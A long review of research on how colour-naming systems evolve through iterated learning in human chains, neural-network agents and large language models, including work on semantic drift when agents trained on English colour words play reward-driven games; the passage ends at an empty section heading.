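People learn color words from others who learned them the same way. A naming system that is hard to learn will change as people pass it on, which might explain why languages have ended up with some efficient systems and not others. In iterated learning, each generation learns a language from examples produced by the one before. Researchers had already tried this with people. Carlsson and colleagues combined it with the reconstruction game to see whether it would lead networks to human-like systems.

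### Chains of human learners

For *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (2013), Jing Xu, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths ran 30 chains of 13 people each. The first person in a chain saw some colors labeled with made-up words. In most chains, a computer had assigned these labels at random. That person then named all 330 chips of the World Color Survey, and the next person learned from a random sample of the answers. Each chain used two to six words, and learners saw six examples per word, so someone learning three words saw 18 chips and had to guess the names of the other 312.

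The random systems quickly became orderly. Xu and colleagues found that, from the fourth person onward, the chains' systems were not significantly farther from the survey's languages than those languages were from one another. All the participants spoke English, but they did not simply recreate English categories. When nine other people sorted the chips using six English color words, their answers were much closer to one another than to the chains' final systems.

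Such chains can reveal which languages learners are inclined toward. Suppose each learner starts with a prior p(h), the probability of each possible language h before any examples. After seeing examples d, the learner picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities p(h|d). If the previous speaker's language was a random draw from the prior, the chance that the learner ends up with language h is

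Σ p(d) p(h|d) = p(h),

where the sum runs over all possible sets of examples. The prior therefore reproduces itself from one generation to the next. Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed in 2007 that chains of such learners settle into this distribution. If people learn in roughly this way, the systems that keep appearing at the end of chains are the ones they favored from the start.

### Simple, informative or efficient

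Researchers disagree about what makes people favor these systems. In 2015, Alexandra Carstensen and colleagues reanalyzed the color chains and found that the systems had become more informative. They got a similar result in a new experiment with words for spatial relations, and suggested that learners may be biased toward informative languages. Guha, Carstensen and Regier had already reported a similar shift in *Language evolution in the lab tends toward informative communication* (2014).

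In *Simplicity and informativeness in semantic category systems*, Carr, Smith and colleagues (2020) reply that learners favor simplicity and that informativeness can be a side effect. In this debate, a language counts as more informative if it has more categories and if they are compact. Carr and colleagues simulated learners who preferred languages with short descriptions. These learners first made scattered categories more compact, which made the languages more informative, and then gradually lost categories, which made the languages less informative. A short chain of learners could therefore seem to show a preference for informativeness that the learners didn't have.

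They then ran 12 chains of people, who had four words for naming 64 circles. The circles came in eight sizes, each with a line at one of eight angles. Each person learned from half the circles and then named them all. The chains continued for at least ten generations, until two people in a row gave identical answers. Only one chain kept all four words. Eight ended with three words, one with two, and two with a single word for every circle. Over the first ten generations, the languages became simpler but no more informative.

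Every chain that kept at least two words divided the circles by angle alone or by size alone. This rule is simple, but it isn't the most compact way to use four words. If the circles form an eight-by-eight grid, the average squared distance from a circle to the center of its category is 2.5 for four square blocks and 5.5 for four strips. A listener trying to reconstruct the circle would usually do better with the blocks.

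That comparison assumes that size and angle matter equally when people judge how similar two circles are. *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression* (Imel, Culbertson and colleagues, 2025) gave angle 70% of the weight and applied the Information Bottleneck model to both the circle chains and the color chains. In both experiments, the systems moved toward the efficiency limit and became more like the optimal systems. The researchers also shuffled each chain's final system 1,000 times. In all but two chains from each experiment, the real system was more efficient than every shuffled copy. The two circle chains that ended with one word could not have passed this test, because shuffling a one-word system doesn't change it.

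The efficiency scores for the circles are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the weight on angle by checking which values made the chains look most efficient. Chains that divided the circles by size would have fit better with a weight of 0.3 or 0.4. But the weight was the same for every generation, so it can't by itself explain why efficiency improved over time.

These results are compatible with those of Carr and colleagues. A language that loses a word may become less informative and still be efficient for its new, lower complexity. Even a language with a single word for everything has an inefficiency of 0. It is harder to explain why most chains stopped before reaching that point, although nobody was using the words to communicate. Imel and colleagues suggest that people may have a flexible bias toward informativeness, or that the result may be an artifact of the experiments.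 For example, participants chose from a fixed list of words, which could have encouraged them to keep using every word. Researchers have since run similar chains with language models (*Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, 2025).

### How the networks learn, play and teach

Carlsson and colleagues added communication within each generation, following a 2015 model by Simon Kirby and colleagues. Kirby's group had studied how languages come to build expressions from meaningful parts. They found that transmission between generations favored simplicity, that communication favored informativeness, and that expressions built from meaningful parts appeared only when both were present. Yi Ren and colleagues introduced the version for neural networks, called neural iterated learning, in a 2020 paper.

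Each generation has a new speaker and a new listener, both small networks with random parameters. The speaker first learns from 300 examples, each pairing a color chip with the name the previous speaker gave it. In the first generation, the names are random. The listener then learns to interpret the speaker by playing the reconstruction game, while the speaker's parameters stay fixed. The reward for near misses is the one Kågebäck and his coauthors used.

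Next, the two networks play the game together and both learn from the reward. During this phase, the speaker can change the language it has just learned to make it more useful. Finally, the speaker names 300 randomly drawn chips. The researchers then discard both networks, so the next generation inherits the language only through these examples. The process repeats until complexity and accuracy each vary by less than 0.1 bits over ten generations, or until generation 250.

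Passing on so few examples makes a large vocabulary hard to preserve. If the speaker has a separate name for each of the 330 chips and is equally likely to be asked about any of them, each name has a 40% chance of not appearing among the 300 examples. The next speaker will then have to call that chip something else. A word that covers a tenth of the chips is practically certain to appear. Joint play favors a larger vocabulary, because finer distinctions allow closer guesses and earn more reward.

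### More human-like systems

The researchers ran the process 100 times for each vocabulary size from 3 to 10 words, and 100 times with 100 words available. The final systems had a median inefficiency of 0.07 bits, compared with 0.09 for the random systems built around prototypes. All the final systems fell within the range of complexity found in the World Color Survey, even when the speaker had 100 words available. They also tended to be closer to the survey's languages than the random systems were.

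In a second experiment, the first generation learned from one of the 302 random systems that were efficient but unlike any surveyed language. Over the generations, the systems' categories changed considerably, and their mean gNID from the closest language fell from 0.38 to 0.25. The systems had little room to become more efficient, and their median inefficiency fell only from 0.09 to 0.07 bits.

The drop to 0.25 probably overstates the pull toward human categories. The researchers chose these 302 systems because they were far from every language, so almost any process that rearranged their categories would bring them closer on average. The runs that began with random names are better evidence. Carlsson and colleagues compared their results with all 800 random systems, including those that already resembled a language, and the results were still closer to human languages. About 14% of these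 runs never settled, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

### Learning or communication alone

To separate the two influences, the researchers also ran each one without the other. When speakers learned from earlier speakers but never played the game, the systems tended to be simpler than human ones, and about 6% ended with one category for all colors. The systems were still quite efficient for their complexity, though this is less impressive for very simple systems, which have little accuracy to lose.

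In the communication-only condition, a single pair of networks played the game, and no new generations replaced them. This was the rerun of the 2020 experiment in which many systems became more complex than any in the survey. When networks both learned from earlier generations and communicated, their systems stayed within the human range.

This supports the view that learning pushes toward simplicity while communication preserves useful distinctions. But pairs in the combined process also had less time to develop fine distinctions, which may partly explain why their systems were simpler. New networks replaced each pair after only 1,000 training steps of joint play, whereas pairs in the communication-only runs could keep refining the same language for up to 250,000. Varying the length of joint play and the number of examples separately would show how much each matters.

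The comparison also mainly concerns complexity. It doesn't establish which process produces the most human-like boundaries among systems that are equally complex.

### Could learning be enough?

Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, argue that learning alone may explain efficient color naming. A learner has to compress many experiences into a limited memory, much as a speaker compresses many meanings into a few words. If learners generalize between the same colors that speakers treat as similar in meaning, the two problems have the same solutions. A good learner should then pass through a series of efficient naming systems on the way to the full language.

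The researchers tested this with self-organizing maps, a type of neural network that had reproduced some of the errors children make with color words. Each map was a 13-by-13 grid of cells that stored colors with their names. Every new example changed the best-matching cell and its neighbors, so nearby cells came to store similar colors. As training went on, each example affected a smaller area, which let the map learn finer distinctions.

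For each language in the World Color Survey, the researchers trained 50 maps on up to 50,000 examples each. The maps started with one name for nearly everything and stayed close to the efficiency limit as they learned more distinctions. They also learned the real languages more accurately than versions shifted along the hue axis to make them less efficient. For both the real and shifted languages, the learned system was closer to the limit than the one that had generated the examples.

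Gyevnar and colleagues also trained maps on 42 optimal systems spread along the limit. The maps learned the simpler systems more accurately than they learned real languages, but did poorly on those with a complexity above about 2.5 bits. This could explain why no language in the survey has a complexity above 2.65 bits, which the Information Bottleneck model does not explain.

However, the design of the maps explains at least part of this ceiling. Each map has only 169 cells, and the rule for updating neighbors makes it hard to give every cell its own name. The researchers confirmed that this biases the maps against complex languages. English is more complex than any language in the survey, yet children learn it, so the ceiling can't be a strict limit on human learning.

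The experiment also did not pass the individual learners' languages on to others. The researchers found no map that had learned a more informative system than the one in its examples, so if a chain of such learners lost a distinction, nothing would reliably bring it back. That fits the overly simple systems that Carlsson and colleagues got from learning alone, and suggests why communication might be necessary to keep a language useful over many generations.

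### Three color words

Languages with three color terms provide a more specific test because their speakers don't use the most efficient three-term system. According to Xu and colleagues, these languages usually have one word for light colors, one for dark colors and one for reddish colors.

Carlsson and colleagues grouped their evolved three-word systems by similarity and found two clusters. The larger one resembled real languages such as Nafaanra, spoken in Ghana, and the smaller one resembled the optimal system. So communication and learning usually led the networks to a human-like system, even though a slightly more efficient one existed.

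The researchers suggest that the human system is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it, and that cultural evolution reaches it more easily than the slightly better system.

Another explanation is that the networks were not trained to maximize efficiency as the Information Bottleneck defines it. Their reward depended on the distance between the target and the guess, and a different three-word system may be best for that reward. Computing that system would help to tell the two explanations apart. If it is the one with words for light, dark and reddish colors, the networks may have found the best solution to their game.

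The match with human languages is also less consistent for larger vocabularies. With four words, 93% of the evolved systems fell into clusters that matched the optimal system and a surveyed language fairly well, while the other 7% had no clear human counterpart. With five or six words, at least one cluster matched human systems fairly well.

### Populations that share a language

Carlsson and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike real speakers, their agents work in pairs where one always speaks and the other always listens. They propose studying larger groups whose members switch roles. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) built such a model in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. Their agents learn only from what they see, the words they exchange and whether the listener picks the right target. The agents share no gradients (the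 signals used to adjust a network's parameters during training) and cannot see one another's internal representations.

In the color version, two agents from the population see the same three colors, and one names a target for the other to find. If the listener gets it wrong, it learns which color was the target. The listener also learns to imitate the speaker, so that it is more likely to choose the same word in that situation if it becomes the speaker in a later round.

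Toquebiau and colleagues measured conventionality as the probability that two agents use the same word for the same target in the same scene. After 2 million rounds, populations of ten agents had the following averages.

| Population | Success | Conventionality | Words making up 95% of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents switch roles and imitate | 99.1% | 93.2% | 8.8 |
| Agents switch roles without imitating | 99.5% | 76.5% | 20.5 |
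| Fixed speakers and listeners | 97.4% | 5.8% | 30.4 |

The populations with fixed roles played well without settling on a common language, because each listener learned to understand every speaker's private vocabulary. Adding imitation alone to fixed-role populations playing a similar game with pictures of faces raised conventionality only from 14% to 19%.

The researchers then tested whether shared conventions make a language easier to learn. They trained populations of 100 agents with different amounts of imitation until the agents reached 95% success at the color game, and then added a newcomer as a listener. Newcomers needed about 10,000 rounds on average to reach the same success rate without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 with the strongest imitation.

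More conventional languages also tend to have fewer words, so it's unclear how much of this advantage comes from agreement and how much from having less to learn. Both could help a language survive from one generation to the next. The experiment measured success, agreement and vocabulary size, but not whether the agents' roughly nine main color words resemble human ones or lie near the efficiency limit.

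The result suggests that a vocabulary can stay small without repeatedly replacing the agents. In this model, agents learn from one another throughout their lives, and imitation cuts the main vocabulary by more than half. Generational turnover may be just one way to create pressure for a language that is easy to learn.

### Why the combination favors human categories

Carlsson and colleagues call it a major open question why their process gives these results. A balance between simplicity and informativeness can explain why the naming systems are about as complex as those of human languages. It doesn't explain why their category boundaries fall in similar places, because systems with quite different boundaries can be equally simple and informative.

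Something else must favor the human boundaries. The irregular shape of CIELAB could make some divisions easier for networks to learn, and a small advantage could build up over many generations. The choice of examples may also matter, because in every phase the researchers drew chips from the need distribution that Zaslavsky's group had inferred from human naming data. The networks therefore trained on some colors more than others, in proportions that reflected how people name colors. The random comparison systems had prototypes drawn evenly from the chart, without this information.

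Repeating the experiment with every chip equally likely would show whether the need distribution contributes to the naming systems' likeness to human ones. Researchers could also apply the process to something other than color to check whether it still leads to human categories when the agents' inputs do not come from a model of human vision.

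## Language models passing on invented color words

The networks in the earlier experiments started with random parameters and learned about color only from a game or from other networks. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, learn by predicting human text, and people write a lot about color. A language model that divides up colors as we do may therefore have just copied our categories. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tried to distinguish such copying from a more general tendency toward efficient categories. They had models name colors in English, then had the ones that did better learn invented color words and pass them on.

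### Naming the chips in English

The first study covered 39 models from the Gemini, Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Olmo and GPT-2 families. They ranged from about 0.2 billion to at least 70 billion parameters. Some were base models, which only continue a text, and others were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been trained further to do what a prompt asks.

Each model named the 330 chips of the World Color Survey one at a time. The prompt gave the chip's red, green and blue values as numbers between 0 and 1 in sRGB, the standard color format for screens. A strong red, for example, was [0.736, 0.131, 0.202]. The model had to choose from 14 English words: the 11 basic color terms plus peach, lavender and maroon.

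Most of the base models and some small instruction-tuned ones produced no coherent categories, and many others made fewer distinctions than English speakers do. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were generally more efficient and closer to English. Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters came closest. Llama 3.3 did much less well, despite being instruction-tuned and having 70 billion parameters.

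Olmo's developers publish versions of the model saved during training, so Imel and Zaslavsky could track how its color naming developed. Its similarity to English barely rose during the first stage, which covered up to 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then jumped within 1,000 steps of the second stage. The researchers connect the jump with instruction tuning because the second stage included instruction data. That stage also included academic and other high-quality text, so the jump could have another cause.

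Some models that failed to reproduce the English color categories had categories like those of another language. The instruction-tuned Olmo 2 with 32 billion parameters and a Qwen model given the color chips as images both had categories similar to those of Mayoruna, a language of the Amazon. The researchers take this as a sign that models may have human-like categories even when they don't match the English ones. A simpler explanation is that merging some English categories produces a system similar to that of a language with fewer color terms.

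### Other tests of color naming

Earlier work on GPT-4 had shown that a model's color categories can depend on the language of the prompt. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave three GPT models the same 330 chips as hex codes, the six-character form of RGB values used in web pages. The models named each chip by choosing from 15 color names in English or Russian, as did 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers. The table gives the agreement between models and people as an adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical categories.

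| Model | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

For comparison, the English speakers' categories agreed with those from earlier laboratory experiments at 0.73 to 0.75. In Russian, GPT-4 separated *siniy* (dark blue) from *goluboy* (light blue), as Russian speakers do. The hex codes were the same in both languages, so the model must have learned this boundary from how people use the words.

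Showing models the colors doesn't necessarily improve their naming. When Imel and Zaslavsky replaced the numbers with colored squares, the smaller models improved, but the larger ones did no better and sometimes did worse. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that accept images, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 111 chips that people name consistently, the models gave the same name as people 83% to 100% of the time. On all 330 chips, they agreed with two computational models of human color naming only 64% to 83% of the time.

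Gomez-Villa and colleagues also let the models name 957 colors freely. All the models shared 21 color terms in English and 22 in Chinese, but only six in French, Japanese and Korean. French speakers certainly have more than six color words, so the researchers attributed the gap to training data. They point out that a single model that is weak in a language is enough to shrink the shared list. In another test, they kept the vision component of one model family fixed and changed only the size of the language component. The 21 shared English terms made up 73% of the answers with 1 billion parameters, 60% with 8 billion and 79% with 14 billion. The color names these models use therefore depend partly on the language component, even when the visual input is the same.

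Training data also matter for models that match images with captions. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared 162 such models on a vocabulary of 100 words. How well they associated words with colors depended heavily on the image-text dataset they were trained on, and many fell short of the human baseline.

Newer chatbots have had only a small test. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed each model eight patches from a standard color chart and asked it to name each patch with one of the eleven basic color terms. Under neutral daylight, no model gave the expected name for more than three patches. The expected name was the standard color name closest to the patch in CIELAB, and no people took the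 test, so people might also disagree with some of the expected names. Eight patches and a single prompt are too few to tell whether these models divide up colors better or worse than Gemini 2.0.

### One generation of a chain

English names can't show whether a model favors efficient categories or just knows English. For their second study, Imel and Zaslavsky therefore adapted the experiment in which Xu and colleagues had people pass on made-up color words. They used four instruction-tuned models that had done fairly well in English: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. (An earlier version of the work, *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, covered only Gemini and Llama.)

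A chain with six labels might use the words Narp, Tovo, Feglu, Mib, Blim and Zarn. The model first receives 36 examples, six times the number of labels. Each example pairs three numbers with a label; for example, [0.736, 0.131, 0.202] might be paired with Tovo. The numbers are sRGB values, but they appear in the prompt as "features", with no mention of color.

In the first generation, the labels are random. In one published prompt, for example, [0.181, 0.202, 0.148] is Narp and [0.189, 0.200, 0.140] is Blim, although both colors are nearly the same dark gray. The researchers check that the model can repeat the labels it has just seen, then have it label all 330 chips one at a time in random order, including the many it has no example for. Each prompt contains the 36 examples, the model's last ten answers, the list of allowed labels and the numbers for the next chip. The researchers accept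 only the six allowed labels as answers from models whose probabilities they can inspect. A slide in the talk by Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, shows them picking the label with the highest probability.

The 330 answers form that generation's naming system. The researchers draw 36 of them at random as examples for the next generation, which is the same model with the same parameters and no memory of the previous round. The process runs for up to 13 generations, the length of the human chains, and ends early if two generations in a row use a single label for everything.

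As in the chains of small networks, rare words can drop out of the examples. A label that covers 5% of the chips has about a 16% chance of being absent from 36 examples, and a 40% chance with the 18 examples of a three-label chain. The next prompt still lists the label as allowed but no longer indicates what it means.

The researchers included the ten previous answers in the prompt as a crude substitute for a human participant's short-term memory. Without these answers, Gemini and Llama more often ended up using one label for every color.

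### From random labels to efficient systems

All four models turned the random labels into more efficient systems, and their chains came close to the efficiency limit after about four generations. The systems also became more like the languages in the World Color Survey. Many chains first became more complex as the model found some order in the random examples, then slowly became simpler while staying near the limit.

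Only Gemini's chains covered the range of complexity found in human languages. The other three models ended up with systems at the simpler end of that range. This makes their efficiency less impressive, since very simple systems always lie close to the limit. When Imel and Zaslavsky ran 20 chains with four smaller models, 19 ended with a single word and one with two.

Gemini's wide range partly reflects the design of the experiment. The researchers started chains with 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 14 labels, and Gemini was good at keeping the distinctions it received. The result doesn't explain why a language would have a particular number of color words.

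The models may also have lost distinctions because they couldn't keep track of the examples. With 14 labels, the prompt contained 84 examples, and only Gemini ever managed to repeat at least about 80% of their labels. Most of the other models' chains fell to low complexity immediately. In the chains with two to six labels, all four models generally reached the 80% level, so poor recall is a less convincing explanation there. *From Tokens to Thoughts* reports a similar tendency in more than 40 language models, whose internal representations of everyday categories keep fewer fine distinctions than people's do.

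Gemini's systems were also more efficient than those from the human chains, and closer to the surveyed languages. People get tired and forget examples, so their chains may contain more noise. But it is odd that a model's systems resemble human languages more than human learners' systems do. One possible reason is that Gemini had already learned a lot about how people name colors.

### Rotation and a simpler learner

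Imel and Zaslavsky applied the rotation test to each chain's final system. Gemini's systems became significantly less efficient and less like human languages when rotated, so compactness alone doesn't explain their scores.

The results were less clear for the other three models. The test is less useful for very simple systems. A language with one word for light colors and one for dark colors hardly changes when its categories move along the hue axis, because every hue has light and dark shades.

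The researchers also replaced the language model with a nearest-neighbor learner, which gives each new chip the label of the most similar example. This rule uses no information about language or efficiency, but it always groups neighboring colors into categories. In chains with 14 labels, Gemini's systems were significantly more efficient and more human-like than the nearest-neighbor learner's. The leading open models' systems resembled human languages significantly less than the learner's did.

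This is good evidence that Gemini was doing more than copying the nearest example. However, the researchers ran the comparison only with 14 labels, where the open models had trouble even repeating their examples. The comparison doesn't show whether any of the models would beat the simple learner with two to six labels.

The simple learner was also at a disadvantage because it measured similarity in sRGB, while the efficiency scores depend on CIELAB. Distances in the two color spaces can differ greatly. Lowering the green value of pure yellow, [1, 1, 0], by 0.3 gives an orange about 45 CIELAB units away, while raising the blue value by 0.3 gives a slightly paler yellow only about 14 units away. The simple learner treats these changes as equally large, although people see the first as larger.

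Gemini may have done better because it had information about which color changes matter to people, or because it was better at finding smooth categories in noisy examples. A nearest-neighbor learner that used CIELAB distances would help test the first explanation, and one that averaged over several nearby sRGB examples would help test the second.

### Circles of different sizes and angles

A small pilot tested whether Gemini would also develop orderly categories outside color. Gemini had four labels for 64 circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside, like the circles Carr and colleagues used with chains of human participants.

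Over the generations, Gemini replaced the random labels with compact categories that depended on both size and angle. Most of the human chains had instead ended with categories based on size alone or angle alone. So although Gemini's categories became more orderly, they did not clearly become more human-like. Imel and Zaslavsky show only four of the chains and leave it to later work to measure whether their efficiency improved.

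The researchers first described each circle with two numbers, its radius and its angle. Gemini had trouble with this, so they showed it pictures instead. They suggest that online text explains which colors RGB numbers represent, but probably doesn't connect these pairs of numbers with a visible shape. If so, Gemini's success with color also depended on knowing what the numbers stood for.

### A bias inherited from people

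Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the better models have a human-like bias toward efficiency and are not merely mimicking their training data. The invented labels make it hard to copy English categories directly. Gemini's final systems also varied with the number of labels. With three labels, the closest match in the survey to one of its systems was Wobé, spoken in Côte d'Ivoire. With four it was Mayoruna, and with 14 it was Chiquitano.

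But Gemini could use what it had learned from people without copying any particular language. It might recognize the three numbers as a color and apply Tovo to everything people would call reddish. Leaving the word "color" out of the prompt doesn't prevent this. In the English task, the prompt asked for a color but didn't say the numbers were RGB values, and Gemini still named most of the chips much as English speakers do.

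Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the English task with the four best models, using CIELAB coordinates instead of sRGB. All four produced much noisier categories that matched English poorly, which suggests that a familiar format matters. CIELAB represents human color perception better than sRGB does, so a model that relied only on the distances between the numbers should have done better with it, while a model that had learned which names go with which RGB values would do worse.

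Marjieh and colleagues had seen the same problem with GPT-4 and blamed the training data, because hex codes are very common in web page code. GPT-4 could still judge how similar two colors were from their CIELAB coordinates, so it could interpret the numbers to some extent. The later study's CIELAB prompt may have been unclear, because it gave three numbers, such as [81.35, 9.68, −11.26], without naming the color space. A person who saw only those numbers might not know how to interpret them either.

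Some evidence also suggests that text is not the whole explanation. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, examined how six models internally represented color descriptions such as "dark green". The similarities between descriptions matched CIELAB distances only weakly (at most about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match), but they matched more closely from one language to another (up to about 0.7). Five of the models had learned from text alone. Models may therefore learn from text which color words belong together without learning much about how the colors look. But these models had at most 9 billion parameters and received words instead of RGB values, so Gemini, which also learned from images, could represent colors considerably more accurately.

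The method can't show where the bias comes from. Under the assumptions of Griffiths and Kalish, a chain reveals what its learners favored from the start, which for a language model includes everything it learned in training. Imel and Zaslavsky acknowledge that the origin of the bias is unclear and suggest training data, instruction tuning and model size as possible sources.

They ran the chains only with sRGB values because they wanted to test the bias under ideal conditions and the models had done so poorly with CIELAB. But CIELAB chains would be especially informative. Because the labels are invented, the model doesn't need to match English words to coordinates. If it has a general bias toward compact, efficient categories, it should do at least as well with CIELAB, where distances between the numbers reflect the color differences people see.

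Researchers could also test this by disguising the sRGB values with one random rotation of all the colors in RGB space, which would change every chip's three numbers but preserve the distances between chips. The nearest-neighbor learner would perform exactly as before. If Gemini still did better, it would have to be using a general skill at learning categories. If its advantage disappeared, it had probably relied on recognizing the colors.

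## Agents that start from English color words and drift

Language models learn human color words from their training text. Researchers can also teach English color words to much smaller networks, then have them play a referential game that rewards only success. Unlike codes that networks invent from scratch, these words have original meanings against which later use can be compared. When a word keeps its form but changes meaning, the change is called semantic drift.

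Language drift came up in earlier attempts to build agents that could talk to people. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) describes two translation networks that communicated through English and drifted dramatically once they were trained for reward. A constraint that kept their messages sounding like English reduced the drift somewhat, but the meanings still didn't match. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), a speaker that described images sometimes used "tree" for the ground. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) describes agents that correctly reconstructed some objects from incorrect messages.

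### Why success doesn't protect meaning

A game with two meanings and two words shows how this can happen. Suppose the speaker uses the words as in English with probability s and otherwise swaps them. The listener interprets them as in English with probability l and otherwise swaps them. The pair then succeeds with probability

s·l + (1 − s)(1 − l).

The success rate equals 1 if both agents always follow English, but also if both always swap the words. The two codes earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on where the agents start. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) shows that they abandon English whenever s + l starts below 1, even if the listener understands English fairly well. If l is 0.7 and s is 0.2, a small increase in s raises the success rate by 0.4 times the increase, while a small decrease in l raises it by 0.6 times the decrease. The listener therefore gives up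 English faster than the speaker picks it up. Adding a suitable second task can eliminate this drift.

If the same holds for larger vocabularies, words that both agents know well should mostly keep their original meanings, while words they barely know could shift to almost any meaning that helps them win the game.

### English lessons, then play

In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) trained color-naming agents in two phases to study how the meanings of existing words change. The agents first learned from a game people had played in English, where one person described one of three colors and a partner had to pick it out. The researchers used 15,434 successful rounds with one-word descriptions, setting aside about 3,000 for testing. After this training, the speaker agents chose the same word as the person in 79% of test rounds. They couldn't have reached 100%, because people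 don't always give a color the same name.

The speaker and listener then played a discrimination game in which the speaker saw the target and two distractors. The reward depended only on how well the listener identified the target, so the agents gained nothing by staying close to English.

The researchers defined a word's prototype as the average of the CIELAB coordinates of all the colors given that name. They measured drift as the distance between the agent's prototype and the human one, averaged over the words the speaker uses. During play, drift rose from 20.3 to 47.3 CIELAB units, and the number of words in use rose from 12.7 to 34.5, closer to the 49 in the human data.

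Some words drifted far from their English meanings. Before play, two speakers used "olive" for a green that a person had called "sage" when it appeared among similar greens. After play, one speaker called it "purple" and the other "gray" in the same context. Both speakers initially used "brown" for a color that a person had called "mauve" among similar colors, but after play one called it "teal" and the other "concrete". When the distractors were clearly different, both speakers still called the first color "green" and the second "red".

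Calling a green "purple" can work well when all three colors are green, because none of them is purple and the listener only has to learn which green the speaker means. But this can't fully explain the drift, since speakers that couldn't see the distractors drifted about as far, from 14.7 to 46.2 units.

Prototype distance also doesn't show how a meaning has changed. If a speaker uses "purple" for 80 purples and for 20 greens about 100 units away, the prototype moves about 20 units, just as it would if the whole category had shifted that far toward green. If a word's meaning spreads evenly in all directions, its prototype stays in place and the measured drift is zero.

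Inspecting the network may not reveal the change either. In one speaker that Zhang and colleagues examined, the internal representations of many words moved noticeably during play, but the main groups of related color words largely stayed together.

### Scattered categories

In a follow-up, *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) looked at the shape of the categories. After the agents had played together, even a common word like "green" could cover scattered parts of color space. The researchers suspected that a speaker and listener that play only with each other develop word meanings that only they share, so they tried giving the speaker 5 or 30 listeners, each of which had learned English separately.

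The researchers also tested whether the agents knew some words too poorly. The human data averaged 328 examples per word, with 2,585 for the most common word and very few for some others. They duplicated the examples of rare words until each word had at least 100 or 200, and left the game unchanged.

The table shows averages over ten runs. Convexity is again the share of each category's convex hull that the category fills. This study also included grayish colors, which the 2025 study left out, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

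| Listeners in play | Minimum examples per word | Success | Words used | Convexity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No play | None | 0.87 | 13.6 | 0.60 | 10.31 |
| No play | 100 | 0.86 | 28.6 | 0.60 | 12.24 |
| No play | 200 | 0.87 | 35.9 | 0.42 | 12.15 |
| 1 | None | 0.94 | 31.8 | 0.24 | 39.69 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.94 | 42.6 | 0.20 | 27.11 |
| 30 | None | 0.92 | 21.7 | 0.31 | 49.19 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.92 | 29.7 | 0.37 | 37.72 |
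| 30 | 200 | 0.93 | 37.2 | 0.26 | 27.74 |
| People | | | 49.0 | 0.32 | |

With one listener and no extra examples, play raised the success rate from 87% to 94%. People did about as well, succeeding in 97% of easy rounds, 90% of intermediate ones and 83% of hard ones, which averages to about 93% for this mix of rounds. But convexity fell from 0.60 to 0.24, and drift nearly quadrupled to 39.69 units, a little less than the distance between a pure yellow and an orange.

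A larger vocabulary doesn't explain these changes. Before play, speakers with at least 100 examples per word used 28.6 words, close to the 31.8 that speakers without extra examples used after play, but their convexity was still 0.60 and their drift only 12.24. Words that speakers learned to use from human examples stayed near their English meanings, while words that came into use during play apparently did not.

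A rough calculation suggests that the new words kept little of their English meaning. If the 13.6 words in use before play didn't move at all, the other 18 or so would have to lie about 62 units from their human prototypes on average to produce a drift of 39.69. That is close to the typical distance between two chips drawn at random from the World Color Survey, which is about 70 units.

### More listeners and more examples

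Without extra examples, the convexity of the speaker's categories rose from 0.24 with one listener to 0.28 with five and 0.31 with 30, close to the human 0.32. But drift also rose, from 39.69 to 41.98 and then 49.19, meaning that the categories' locations moved further from the human ones.

The increase in drift is surprising because English was the only code all the listeners shared at the start. Zhang and colleagues suggest that group communication favors consistent conventions, which need not be human-like. But the increase is large only without extra examples. With at least 200 examples per word, drift was 27.11 with one listener and 27.74 with 30.

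The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of having more listeners. The researchers divided 30 passes through the training data among the listeners, however many there were, so in a group of 30 each got only one. The speaker trained with the listeners one after another, so its color names never had to work for several at once. Switching listeners from round to round, with the same amount of training for each, would better test whether having several listeners prevents naming conventions that work for only one pair.

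The agents' roles may also affect drift, since the speaker in these experiments never has to understand anyone else's words. Alternating between speaking and listening helped the agents of Toquebiau and colleagues settle on a shared vocabulary, but those agents started without human words, so their vocabulary did not have to match English.

Extra examples of rare words reduced drift more reliably. With one listener, drift fell from 39.69 with no extra examples to 35.11 with at least 100 examples per word and 27.11 with at least 200. Success stayed at 0.94, so the agents kept more of the English meanings without losing more rounds. This fits the two-word game, where agents are more likely to keep a word's original meaning if they already use it reliably.

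The extra training did not fully stop words from drifting, though. Speakers trained on at least 200 examples per word used an average of 35.9 words before play and 42.6 afterward. Some of the words they already used must have drifted, because if only the added words had, those would be over 100 units from their human prototypes on average, which is implausibly far.

But with one listener, the extra examples also lowered convexity from 0.24 to 0.20, possibly because it is harder to keep more categories compact.

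### The most human-like setting

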